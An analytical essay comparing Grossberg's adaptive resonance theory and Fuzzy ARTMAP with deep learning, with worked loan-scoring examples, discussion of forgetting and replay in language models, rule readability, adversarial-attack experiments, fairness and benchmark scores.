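ART addresses what Grossberg calls the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem of learning quickly without losing earlier knowledge. People can learn a new friend's face without forgetting their family's faces. To do something similar, an ART network has one layer of units for features and another for categories, with weights running in both directions between them. A separate orienting system checks how well an input fits the category the network has chosen.

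Suppose an input has ten features, each either present or absent. The network processes it as follows:

1. The input activates the units for its ten features.
2. These units send signals through their weights to the category layer. The categories compete, and usually only the one with the strongest signal stays active.
3. The winning category sends signals back to the feature layer. They represent the features it has learned to expect, which Grossberg calls its top-down expectation.
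4. Features that belong to both the input and the expectation stay active, and the network suppresses the rest. If seven of the ten remain, the match is 0.7.
5. The orienting system compares the match with a setting called vigilance. If vigilance is 0.6, the match is good enough, and the two layers reinforce each other's activity. Grossberg calls this state resonance, and only then does the category learn, keeping the seven shared features.
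6. If vigilance is 0.8, the match is too poor. The orienting system switches the category off, which is called a reset, and the network tries another. If no existing category fits, it starts a new one.

A new category can match an unfamiliar input because its top-down weights all start high, so its expected pattern initially includes every feature. Learning then removes the features that the input lacks. Once learning has settled, a familiar input activates its best-matching category without a search.

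Backpropagation changes weights in response to an error, whereas a mismatch in ART only starts a search. An input that is very different from a category therefore cannot alter that category. Grossberg calls this match learning, and it is the main reason ART networks keep their memories.

Grossberg derived the design in 1980 from a thought experiment about how a system could correct an error if none of its cells could detect that one had occurred. In his 2025 article, he claims that this derivation makes ART the only class of models able to correct their own errors in a changing world. The thought experiment gives a good reason for including something like the orienting system, but proving that ART is the only such class would require ruling out every alternative design. In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) more modestly says that ART is not a "theory of everything". The brain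 also has to control movement, and he says catastrophic forgetting is a good property in that kind of learning, because an adult should not move her arms using settings she learned as a baby.

### Fuzzy ART, worked through

The first ART network for engineering, ART 1, accepted only binary features, meaning each was either present or absent. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended it to features with any value from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes Fuzzy ART as arguably the most widely used ART model.

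Fuzzy ART first adds to each input x its complement, 1 − x. A borrower with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.6 becomes

I = (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4)

This is called complement coding. The coded values always add up to the number of original features, here 2, so an input gains no advantage just from having large values.

Each category j has a list of weights, wⱼ. The symbol ∧ means taking the smaller number in each position, and |·| means adding up the numbers in a list. The network uses three formulas:

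Choice: Tⱼ = |I ∧ wⱼ| / (α + |wⱼ|)

Match: |I ∧ wⱼ| / |I| ≥ ρ

Update: new wⱼ = β(I ∧ wⱼ) + (1 − β)wⱼ

The category with the highest choice value wins. It can learn only if its match is at least the vigilance, ρ. The learning rate, β, sets how far its weights then move. The parameter α is a small positive number, treated as zero below.

Suppose category A contains borrowers with incomes of 0.2 to 0.4 and debts of 0.6 to 0.7. Its weights, (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3), are the two lower limits followed by 1 minus each upper limit. Category B contains borrowers with incomes of 0.7 to 0.9 and debts of 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows how these two categories and an unused one respond to the new borrower.

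| Category | Weights | Smaller values | Choice | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.6/1.7 ≈ 0.94 | 1.6/2 = 0.8 |
| B | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 1.1/1.6 ≈ 0.69 | 1.1/2 = 0.55 |
| Unused | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |

Category A wins. If vigilance is 0.75, its match of 0.8 is high enough. With β = 1, known as fast learning, its weights become (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3). Its income range widens to 0.2–0.5 to include the new borrower, and its debt range is unchanged.

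If vigilance is 0.9, the network rejects A and then B. The unused category always matches perfectly, so the network assigns the borrower to it, creating a new category with an income of exactly 0.5 and debts of exactly 0.6.

On a graph of income against debt, each category is a rectangle, and with more features it is a box in more dimensions. With d features, vigilance ρ limits the sum of the box's side lengths to d(1 − ρ). For income and debt, that limit is 0.5 when vigilance is 0.75 and 0.2 when it is 0.9. After admitting the new borrower, A's sides add up to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is within the limit only at the lower vigilance.

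### Why the memories last

The update formula can only lower weights, so a box can only grow. A borrower inside category A today will still be inside it after the network has learned about a million others. Carpenter and colleagues report that with fast learning and a finite set of inputs, learning stabilizes after one presentation of each input. They also say that Fuzzy ARTMAP, the version for labelled data, needed five passes through a benchmark on which backpropagation needed 20,000.

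Brito da Silva and colleagues call a network stable if a category's weights never return to an earlier value after changing, and if endlessly repeating the inputs produces only a finite number of categories. A network could meet both conditions and still misjudge most borrowers, because the stability guarantee covers memory and not accuracy.

Boxes that never shrink also preserve mistakes. If a clerk typed the new borrower's income as 0.5 when it was really 0.3, fast learning would permanently widen A's income range. Carpenter and colleagues therefore offer an option in which a new category learns its first case immediately but changes slowly afterwards. With β = 0.1, the upper limit on A's income would rise only from 0.4 to 0.41, and it would approach 0.5 only if similar cases kept arriving. Slow learning does not remove patterns that no longer hold, so A's box would remain even if borrowers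 in that category stopped defaulting after a recession.

### Turning categories into rules

Fuzzy ART groups similar cases without using labels. Fuzzy ARTMAP adds a second ART network and a "map field" that links the categories of the two. For example, the first network could group images of objects while the second learns the objects' names. When the task is only to assign labels, developers often replace the second network with a list of the labels.

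Suppose A's borrowers all defaulted and B's all repaid. If the new borrower also defaulted, the network's prediction was right and A can expand. Anyone can then read A as a rule:

IF income is between 0.2 and 0.5 AND debts are between 0.6 and 0.7 THEN predict default.

But suppose she repaid. Category A passed the match test at a vigilance of 0.75, yet its prediction was wrong. Fuzzy ARTMAP responds with match tracking, which temporarily raises vigilance to just above the match that led to the error:

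ρ = 0.8 + ε

where ε is a tiny positive number. Category A now fails the test, and so does B, although B has the right label. The network creates category C for the new borrower, labels it "repaid", and returns vigilance to 0.75 before the next case. A's income range stays at 0.2–0.4.

Grossberg calls this minimax learning because raising vigilance only as much as necessary is meant to minimize errors while keeping categories as general as possible. The principle is sensible, but the results are less clear-cut. Brito da Silva and colleagues cite a 2003 study which found that leaving out match tracking produced simpler networks that generalized better to new cases.

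The limits in the rules are the network's own weights, so the rules are faithful to the network in a way that a LIME explanation may not be. Grossberg gives the example of a hospital that uses patients' symptoms, treatments and test results to predict how long they will stay. Each rule describes a category in general, and staff can read its ranges to see how much variation it allows. They can also check which features remained active after the match test for a particular patient, which helps explain that patient's prediction.

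Reading the rules is not always enough to know what the network will do, however. Imagine an applicant with an income of 0.45 and debts of 0.6. She falls outside both A, where incomes stop at 0.4, and C, where income is exactly 0.5. The network still makes a prediction by comparing choice values:

A: 1.65/1.7 ≈ 0.971

C: 1.95/2 = 0.975

C wins narrowly, so the network predicts that she will repay. She is equally far from both categories, but the choice formula favours the smaller one. A complete explanation would have to include this comparison, but it would still be short enough to check by hand, an advantage over a deep network.

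The advantage shrinks as the number of categories grows. Carpenter (1996) acknowledges in *Distributed Activation, Search, and Learning by ART and ARTMAP Neural Networks* that allowing only one category to win keeps memories stable but can make categories proliferate when learning is fast. A loan officer could read ten rules about income and debt but would get little from 2,000 rules with 30 ranges each, even though each rule would be faithful to the model.

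### The 1987 simulations

In 1987, Carpenter and Grossberg published two ART 1 simulations that illustrate what top-down expectations and vigilance do. Grossberg describes both in his 2020 article.

In the first, they repeatedly showed the network four patterns in the order A, B, C, A, D. Pattern A contained all the features of B, C and D. When they removed the top-down expectations, the network put A in category 1 the first time it appeared in each pass and in category 2 the second time, so it never settled on a category for A. When they restored the expectations, the network's categories became stable.

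The top-down expectations prevent a category from acquiring features it has already excluded. Suppose a category has learned a pattern with features 1 and 2, and is then selected for a larger pattern with features 1, 2, 3 and 4. Matching the larger pattern against the category's expectation keeps only the features the two patterns share, so the category still stores 1 and 2. Without this matching, it can learn all four features and stop representing the smaller pattern.

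Carpenter and Grossberg showed that infinitely many sequences cause the same problem. But they compared ART with a version that lacked expectations, not with a network trained by backpropagation. Their simulation is therefore good evidence that expectations stabilize ART, but it doesn't measure how much a deep network forgets.

In the second simulation, the network received the first 20 letters of the alphabet as unlabeled patterns of black and white pixels. At a vigilance of 0.5, it formed four categories, one of which included A, B, C and D. At 0.8, it formed nine, and C no longer shared a category with A and B. At the maximum of 1, every letter would have its own category.

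Lower vigilance therefore gives people fewer categories to read, but each one is vaguer. The category that contained A, B, C and D kept only black pixels that its letters shared, so its pattern may not look like any letter. A network also cannot learn the alphabet from similarity alone. Grossberg points out that E and F look much alike, and that treating them as different letters is a cultural convention. A network needs labels to learn this convention, and match tracking then separates the two letters.

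Brito da Silva and colleagues call vigilance the most important setting in any ART model and say that people often choose it by trial and error. They list the order of the training data as another unsolved problem. For example, a Fuzzy ART network with one feature and a vigilance of 0.7 cannot form a category wider than 0.3. If it learns the incomes 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in ascending order, it groups 0.2 with 0.4 and puts 0.6 in a separate category. In descending order, it groups 0.6 with 0.4 and leaves 0.2 alone. Two banks that trained on identical records in different orders could therefore give the same borrower different explanations, each accurate for that bank's network.

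### Seventeen differences and a long list of uses

In 1988 Grossberg published a list of 17 differences between ART and backpropagation, which he repeats in his 2020 article. Several concern speed, the need for labelled data or resemblance to the brain. The table gives those most directly relevant to trust.

| Criterion | ART, according to Grossberg | Backpropagation, according to Grossberg |
|---|---|---|
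| Memory stability | Stabilizes its own learning, however many inputs it receives | Can forget catastrophically |
| Memory stability | Can keep learning indefinitely | Someone must stop the learning when the database gets too large |
| Explainability | Focuses on critical features | Changes its weights passively |
| Explainability | Tests hypotheses and searches its memory | Changes its weights passively |
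| Reliability | Learns in a changing, unexpected world | Learns in a stable, controlled one |
| Reliability | Goes directly to the best match | Can get stuck on a solution that small changes cannot improve |

The 2025 article counts the lack of explainability among the 17 problems, but no item on the list mentions it by name. The closest items are the two in the table and the description of ART as a "production system", meaning one that works by rules. The last row of the table is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the best match is only the stored category that fits an input most closely, and its label may still be wrong. The list does not cover fairness, accountability or deliberate attacks. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) test deliberate attacks in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*.

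Grossberg also points to ART's practical uses. His best-known example is a system that Boeing used in designing the 777 airliner. It retrieved designs from a collection of millions of parts, each described by many features. Engineers can inspect what the system finds, so an occasional poor match does little harm. He also cites cancer diagnosis, the control of nuclear power plants and mobile robots, the analysis of satellite images, signature verification, air quality monitoring and the detection of sleep apnoea. Mistakes in some of these uses could be much more serious.

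For a computational reliabilist, a history of use is evidence of reliability, but that history should include failures as well as successes. Grossberg lists applications of ART but doesn't give their error rates or say how many projects tried ART and abandoned it. He reports that ART beat other models in benchmark studies, which is more useful evidence, although a model that does better on one dataset may not do better on another.

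Grossberg attributes deep learning's success partly to huge databases and fast computers, but mainly to its use on problems that "any reasonable model can handle". If that is a good reason to discount deep learning's applications but not ART's, he would need to show that the problems ART has solved were harder.

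## Does adaptive resonance theory meet the criteria better than deep learning?

Grossberg argues that deep learning is unreliable because it forgets and untrustworthy because nobody can explain it, and that ART has neither fault. Recent experiments on language models and Fuzzy ARTMAP make it possible to check much of this.

### Why further training causes forgetting

Further training reduces a network's error on the new data without taking the old data into account. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. The right answer is 1 for an old case with inputs (1, 0), and 0 for a new case with inputs (1, 1). The unit starts with weights of (1, 0), which give the right answer for the old case but give 1 for the new one. Training on the new case alone lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The unit now gives the right answer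 for the new case, but its answer for the old case has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Weights of (1, −1) would have been right for both the old case and the new one, but nothing directed the training towards them.

A network whose weights stay fixed cannot forget in this way, however many cases it processes. *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* says the danger arises while a network is "being trained". Grossberg's criticism therefore applies when a bank updates its loan network, not while the network assesses applicants between updates.

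### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old cases with the new ones during training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the quantity to be minimized as

total error = error on new data + λ × replay error

where λ sets how much the old material counts. If training on the two-weight unit includes the old case, the weights settle at (1, −1). The weight protection that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed reaches the same result by another route. The second input was 0 in the old case, so the second weight did not affect that answer, and training can change it freely while holding the first weight still.

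Developers who want to train a language model further often lack its original training text, so Marek and colleagues had models generate their own replay text. They trained a small model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the model completely lost its earlier skills. When it also trained on examples generated by a frozen copy of itself, it lost none of them.

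They then taught Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to a version of Meta's Llama model with about a billion weights. Ordinary training lowered its scores on tests of science and general knowledge, and replay prevented almost all of the loss. The most effective form penalized changes in the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word:

penalty = Σ p(old) × ln[p(old) / p(new)]

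If the old model gave two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is zero when the new model gives the same probabilities and about 0.37 when it gives each word 0.5. The details of replay matter, because simply training the model to predict text from another developer's collection made it forget more than no replay did. In a separate test, LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, learned less and forgot more than ordinary training.

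Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a network that has no spare capacity. A unit with a single weight gives the same output whenever its input is 1, so it cannot learn to output 1 in one such case and 0 in another. Marek and colleagues found the same limit when they taught Spanish to models trained mostly on English. A model trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English, but a small model trained on 17,000 per weight could not learn Spanish without losing some English. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, so forgetting could remain a problem for those models.

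Weight protection has been harder to apply to language models because it requires, as *MSSR* (2026) explains, reliable estimates of how much each of billions of weights matters. Replay is already in practical use. For example, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers mixed original training data with text from the unmodified model when they further trained Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model.

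*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that replay can even help with the new task, making training data up to about twice as effective. But it also cites studies of losses that an average score can hide. A model may keep its overall accuracy while failing many questions it used to answer correctly, or it may get worse at following instructions and judging its own confidence. Researchers were still proposing new forms of replay in November 2026, including *InstructReplay* (2026).

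### Are the remedies epicycles?

Grossberg's comparison with epicycles was about weight protection and similar techniques, but replay also needs someone to supply old material and choose λ. Still, replay prevents most forgetting in a network with spare capacity if the developer can store old cases or generate substitutes.

His objection is stronger when a machine must learn from each case as it arrives and cannot store any. Such a machine cannot replay past cases, and generating substitutes takes extra computation and a model able to produce them. Fuzzy ARTMAP can learn under these conditions, which is an advantage.

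However, ART's stability is limited. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and by that definition Fuzzy ARTMAP can forget. Suppose category A, which covers incomes of 0.2 to 0.4 and debts of 0.6 to 0.7, has learned from a borrower with an income of 0.3 and debts of 0.65 who defaulted. Two later borrowers, one with an income of 0.28 and debts of 0.64 and the other with an income of 0.32 and debts of 0.66, repay. Match tracking rejects A for both, and the network creates a small category labelled "repaid" that spans them. The earlier borrower now lies inside both categories. The choice formula favours the smaller one, so the network predicts that she would repay, although A's weights have not changed.

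This change affects only borrowers in or near the new box, whereas a backpropagation update can alter predictions for very different borrowers. ART limits the damage from new learning, but it guarantees stable categories, not stable predictions. Cairns and colleagues note that the boundaries between Fuzzy ARTMAP's predictions can shift substantially as it learns.

### What do 56,000 rules explain?

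Cairns and colleagues tested Fuzzy ARTMAP on four collections of small images, showing it each training image once. The table gives their results at a vigilance of 0.9.

| Images | Training images | Categories | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, handwritten digits | 7,291 | About 6,000 | 92.3% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | About 56,000 | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 60,000 | About 57,000 | 80.7% |
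| EMNIST-Letters, handwritten letters | 124,800 | About 114,000 | 80.8% |

Deep networks have classified about 99 per cent of MNIST digits correctly since the late 1990s, so the readable network made about five times as many errors.

It also did little summarizing. If s of the 56,000 MNIST categories each hold one image, and the others hold at least two, then

s + 2 × (56,000 − s) ≤ 60,000

so s is at least 52,000. With fast learning, a category that holds one image is an exact copy of it. The network had stored most of its training images and was labelling new ones by their resemblance to them.

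People can read each category as a rule, but the rule gives a range of brightness for each of 784 pixels. Reading all the rules at one a minute would take more than 900 hours, and the reader would still not know what distinguishes a 7 from other digits. The network as a whole is opaque in much the same way as a deep network.

Individual predictions are easier to explain. To show why the network classified an image as a 7, an engineer can display the stored 7 that won the competition. This explanation is faithful. However, if the network had been trained on hospital patients' records, the explanation would expose one of those records, as would any explanation that uses similar cases.

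Lower vigilance would reduce the number of categories, but Cairns and colleagues found that settings below 0.5 were too inaccurate to be competitive. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe one category per training case as an uncommon worst case, and these networks came close to it. Using several categories to represent each input could slow this growth, but their survey lists as an unsolved problem how to do so without losing ART's speed and stability.

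These results are not a fair measure of the best accuracy ART can achieve. Cairns and colleagues were studying attacks and chose the collections as controlled tests, not to set records. They gave the network raw pixels in a long list, so shifting a digit slightly to one side could produce a very different input. A network that receives a few meaningful measurements, such as income and debts, may need far fewer categories. The tests do show that it is hard to judge how explainable a rule-based model is without knowing how many rules it has.

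### Attacks fitted to the network

Fuzzy ARTMAP chooses a single winning category, and this abrupt choice gives an attacker no useful gradient. Cairns and colleagues got around this by calculating a smooth score for each label, which they used only to plan the attack:

score for a label = Σ exp(Tⱼ/τ) over its categories / Σ exp(Tₖ/τ) over all categories

T is a category's choice value, and τ, which they set to 0.01, controls how strongly the score favours the winner.

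In the loan example, an applicant has an income of 0.44 and debts of 0.6. Category A, which predicts default, has a choice value of about 0.976, and category C, which predicts repayment, has 0.970. The network therefore predicts default, and the smooth score for repayment is 34 per cent. At an income of 0.45, the smooth score rises to 61 per cent, and the network predicts repayment because C now has the higher choice value. The network's prediction changes abruptly, but the smooth score rises gradually, so an attacker can tell in advance that a higher income will help.

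The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded on images the network had classified correctly.

| Attacker's resources | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the network | 100% | 89% | 100% | 96% |
| A separate deep network trained on the same data | 97% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| 5,000 queries for each image | 64% | 28% | 61% | 80% |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 35 per cent of the full range of brightness. That is more than 20 times the 4/255 limit common in tests on photographs, and people could easily see changes of that size. The results show that ART's design does not by itself protect against attacks. Cairns and colleagues did not run the same attacks against deep networks, so it is unclear whether ART or deep networks are more vulnerable. Full access includes the category weights, so a company that published its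 readable rules would give attackers what they need for the most effective attack.

Training on attacked images helped only if the researchers did it carefully. Their best method started with mild attacks, moved to stronger ones, and trained the network only on attacked images that fooled it. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 30 per cent, the method raised accuracy on MNIST from 31.7 to 45.8 per cent, counting only images the network had originally got right. It also increased the number of categories to about 89,000, more than the number of original training images.

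Another method prepared all the attacks in advance against the original network. Training then changed the network, and its final accuracy on MNIST under a fresh attack was 0.0 per cent. But on USPS and Fashion-MNIST, the same method gave the best protection against attacks prepared against a separate network. An evaluator who tried only those attacks would have recommended the method that did worst against an attacker with full access.

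### A readable score that misleads

The match score looks like a natural warning signal. A bank, for example, could send any application that matches its category poorly to a loan officer. Flagging poor matches would initially have been of some use on the USPS images, where ordinary images had an average match of 0.997 and attacked ones 0.987. A randomly chosen ordinary image would have a higher match than a randomly chosen attacked one 72 per cent of the time.

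After training on attacks that had fooled the network, the average match was 0.968 for ordinary images and 0.983 for attacked ones. The ordinary image now had the higher match only 38 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A bank that kept its old rule would have sent loan officers mostly honest applications and let more of the manipulated ones through.

Cairns and colleagues report this reversal only for USPS, but they also prove that after such training a higher match score does not necessarily mean a prediction is more likely to be right. The score remained as easy to read and still measured how closely an image fitted a stored category, but only a new test could reveal that it had stopped indicating attacks. The researchers recommend repeating that test whenever the training method changes.

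The readable categories did help in finding out what had gone wrong. Each category is a box with known limits, so a program can calculate how far boxes with different labels overlap, even when there are thousands of categories that no person would read. During defensive training on USPS, the smallest separation between such boxes fell from 0.036 to 0.008. This drop had not shown up in the accuracy figures or category counts. Similar checks on a deep network usually need additional tools, and someone would then have to verify their results.

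The diagnosis did not lead to a better defence. The researchers added a rule against enlarging a box if the enlarged box would overlap too much with a box of another label. At the settings that worked best, the rule blocked every enlargement, so the network behaved just as it did under ordinary training on attacks.

### Deep ARTMAP and the order of the data

In *Deep ARTMAP*, Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2025) propose stacking several ART networks. Each network receives a different transformation of the same case, and the categories in one layer divide into narrower categories in the next. In their example, the word "bird" covers many photographs, and each photograph covers several recordings of that species' song.

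The transformation can be any function, so a first step could turn raw pixels into strokes or edges before they reach an ART network. This might reduce the number of categories, but Melton and colleagues describe the design without reporting accuracy tests. They also warn that the choice and order of transformations strongly affect the result, and that users may need to experiment. If the transformation is itself a deep network, the rules will describe features that nobody can interpret. Retraining that network would also change the inputs that the ART categories depend on, which ART's stable memory could not prevent.

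Stacking also does not remove ART's dependence on the order of its training data. A common remedy is to train several networks on the same data in different orders and combine their predictions by voting. This can make predictions steadier, but anyone explaining a decision then has to account for several sets of rules.

Some ART researchers see less conflict between ART and backpropagation than Grossberg does. Brito da Silva and colleagues cite a conjecture that the division between learning from matches and learning from errors is probably false, and they describe ART systems that adjust some of their settings by following a gradient. They think combining the two kinds of learning could produce systems that learn quickly and improve gradually, as animals seem to.

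### Fairness and accountability

Published work on ART seems to contain little about fairness or accountability. Brito da Silva and colleagues mention neither in their discussion of ART's advantages and open problems. The attack experiments used data on digits, letters and clothes, so they did not test whether a network treats groups of people equally.

With a small ART network, an auditor could see whether a category covers only women or only one postcode. But readable rules can still produce unequal error rates, as the rule lists for predicting arrests did.

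Order dependence also creates a fairness problem. A bank might refuse an applicant only because its network was trained on one earlier borrower's record before another's. The rule behind the refusal would be readable and faithful, but the bank could not justify letting chance affect the decision. To detect this, an auditor would have to retrain the network on the same records in several orders, which would be impossible if the bank had discarded each record after use, as ART allows.

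### An outdated score

Language models have long surpassed the olympiad scores below 5 per cent that Grossberg's 2025 article cited against them. In a version of the study he cited, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), the best model already scored around 30 per cent, though most still scored under 5. Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 per cent on the 2026 olympiad. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026).

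School competitions have become too easy to distinguish the best models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) now use questions from recent research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6 per cent on these, whereas the best model a year earlier scored just under 20. They also ask models to prove false statements. GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one in the August 2026 set. This result is more relevant to trust than its score, because a confident false proof could mislead a mathematician.

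Low scores in mathematics are therefore no longer a reason to prefer ART over deep learning. Grossberg's alternative, ChatSOME, is a model of how people learn to connect sentences with what they see and feel. He describes it in general terms, and it has not been tested as a replacement for a system that writes proofs.

### Where ART could be the better choice

The case for ART is strongest when a machine must keep learning from a few meaningful measurements but cannot store them. For example, a monitor on a factory tool might learn from temperature and vibration, adding a category when it detects a new kind of fault. New learning would not erase its older categories, and an engineer could read them all if there were only a few dozen. She would still have to test how often the monitor missed a fault.

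A bank, by contrast, can keep its records, update its model once a month and test each version before using it, so it has less need for a network that learns from each case only once. If it wants a model that people can read, a scorecard or an additive model will usually be shorter than a large set of ART categories. The bank can also fit either one to all its records at once, so the order in which they arrived doesn't matter.
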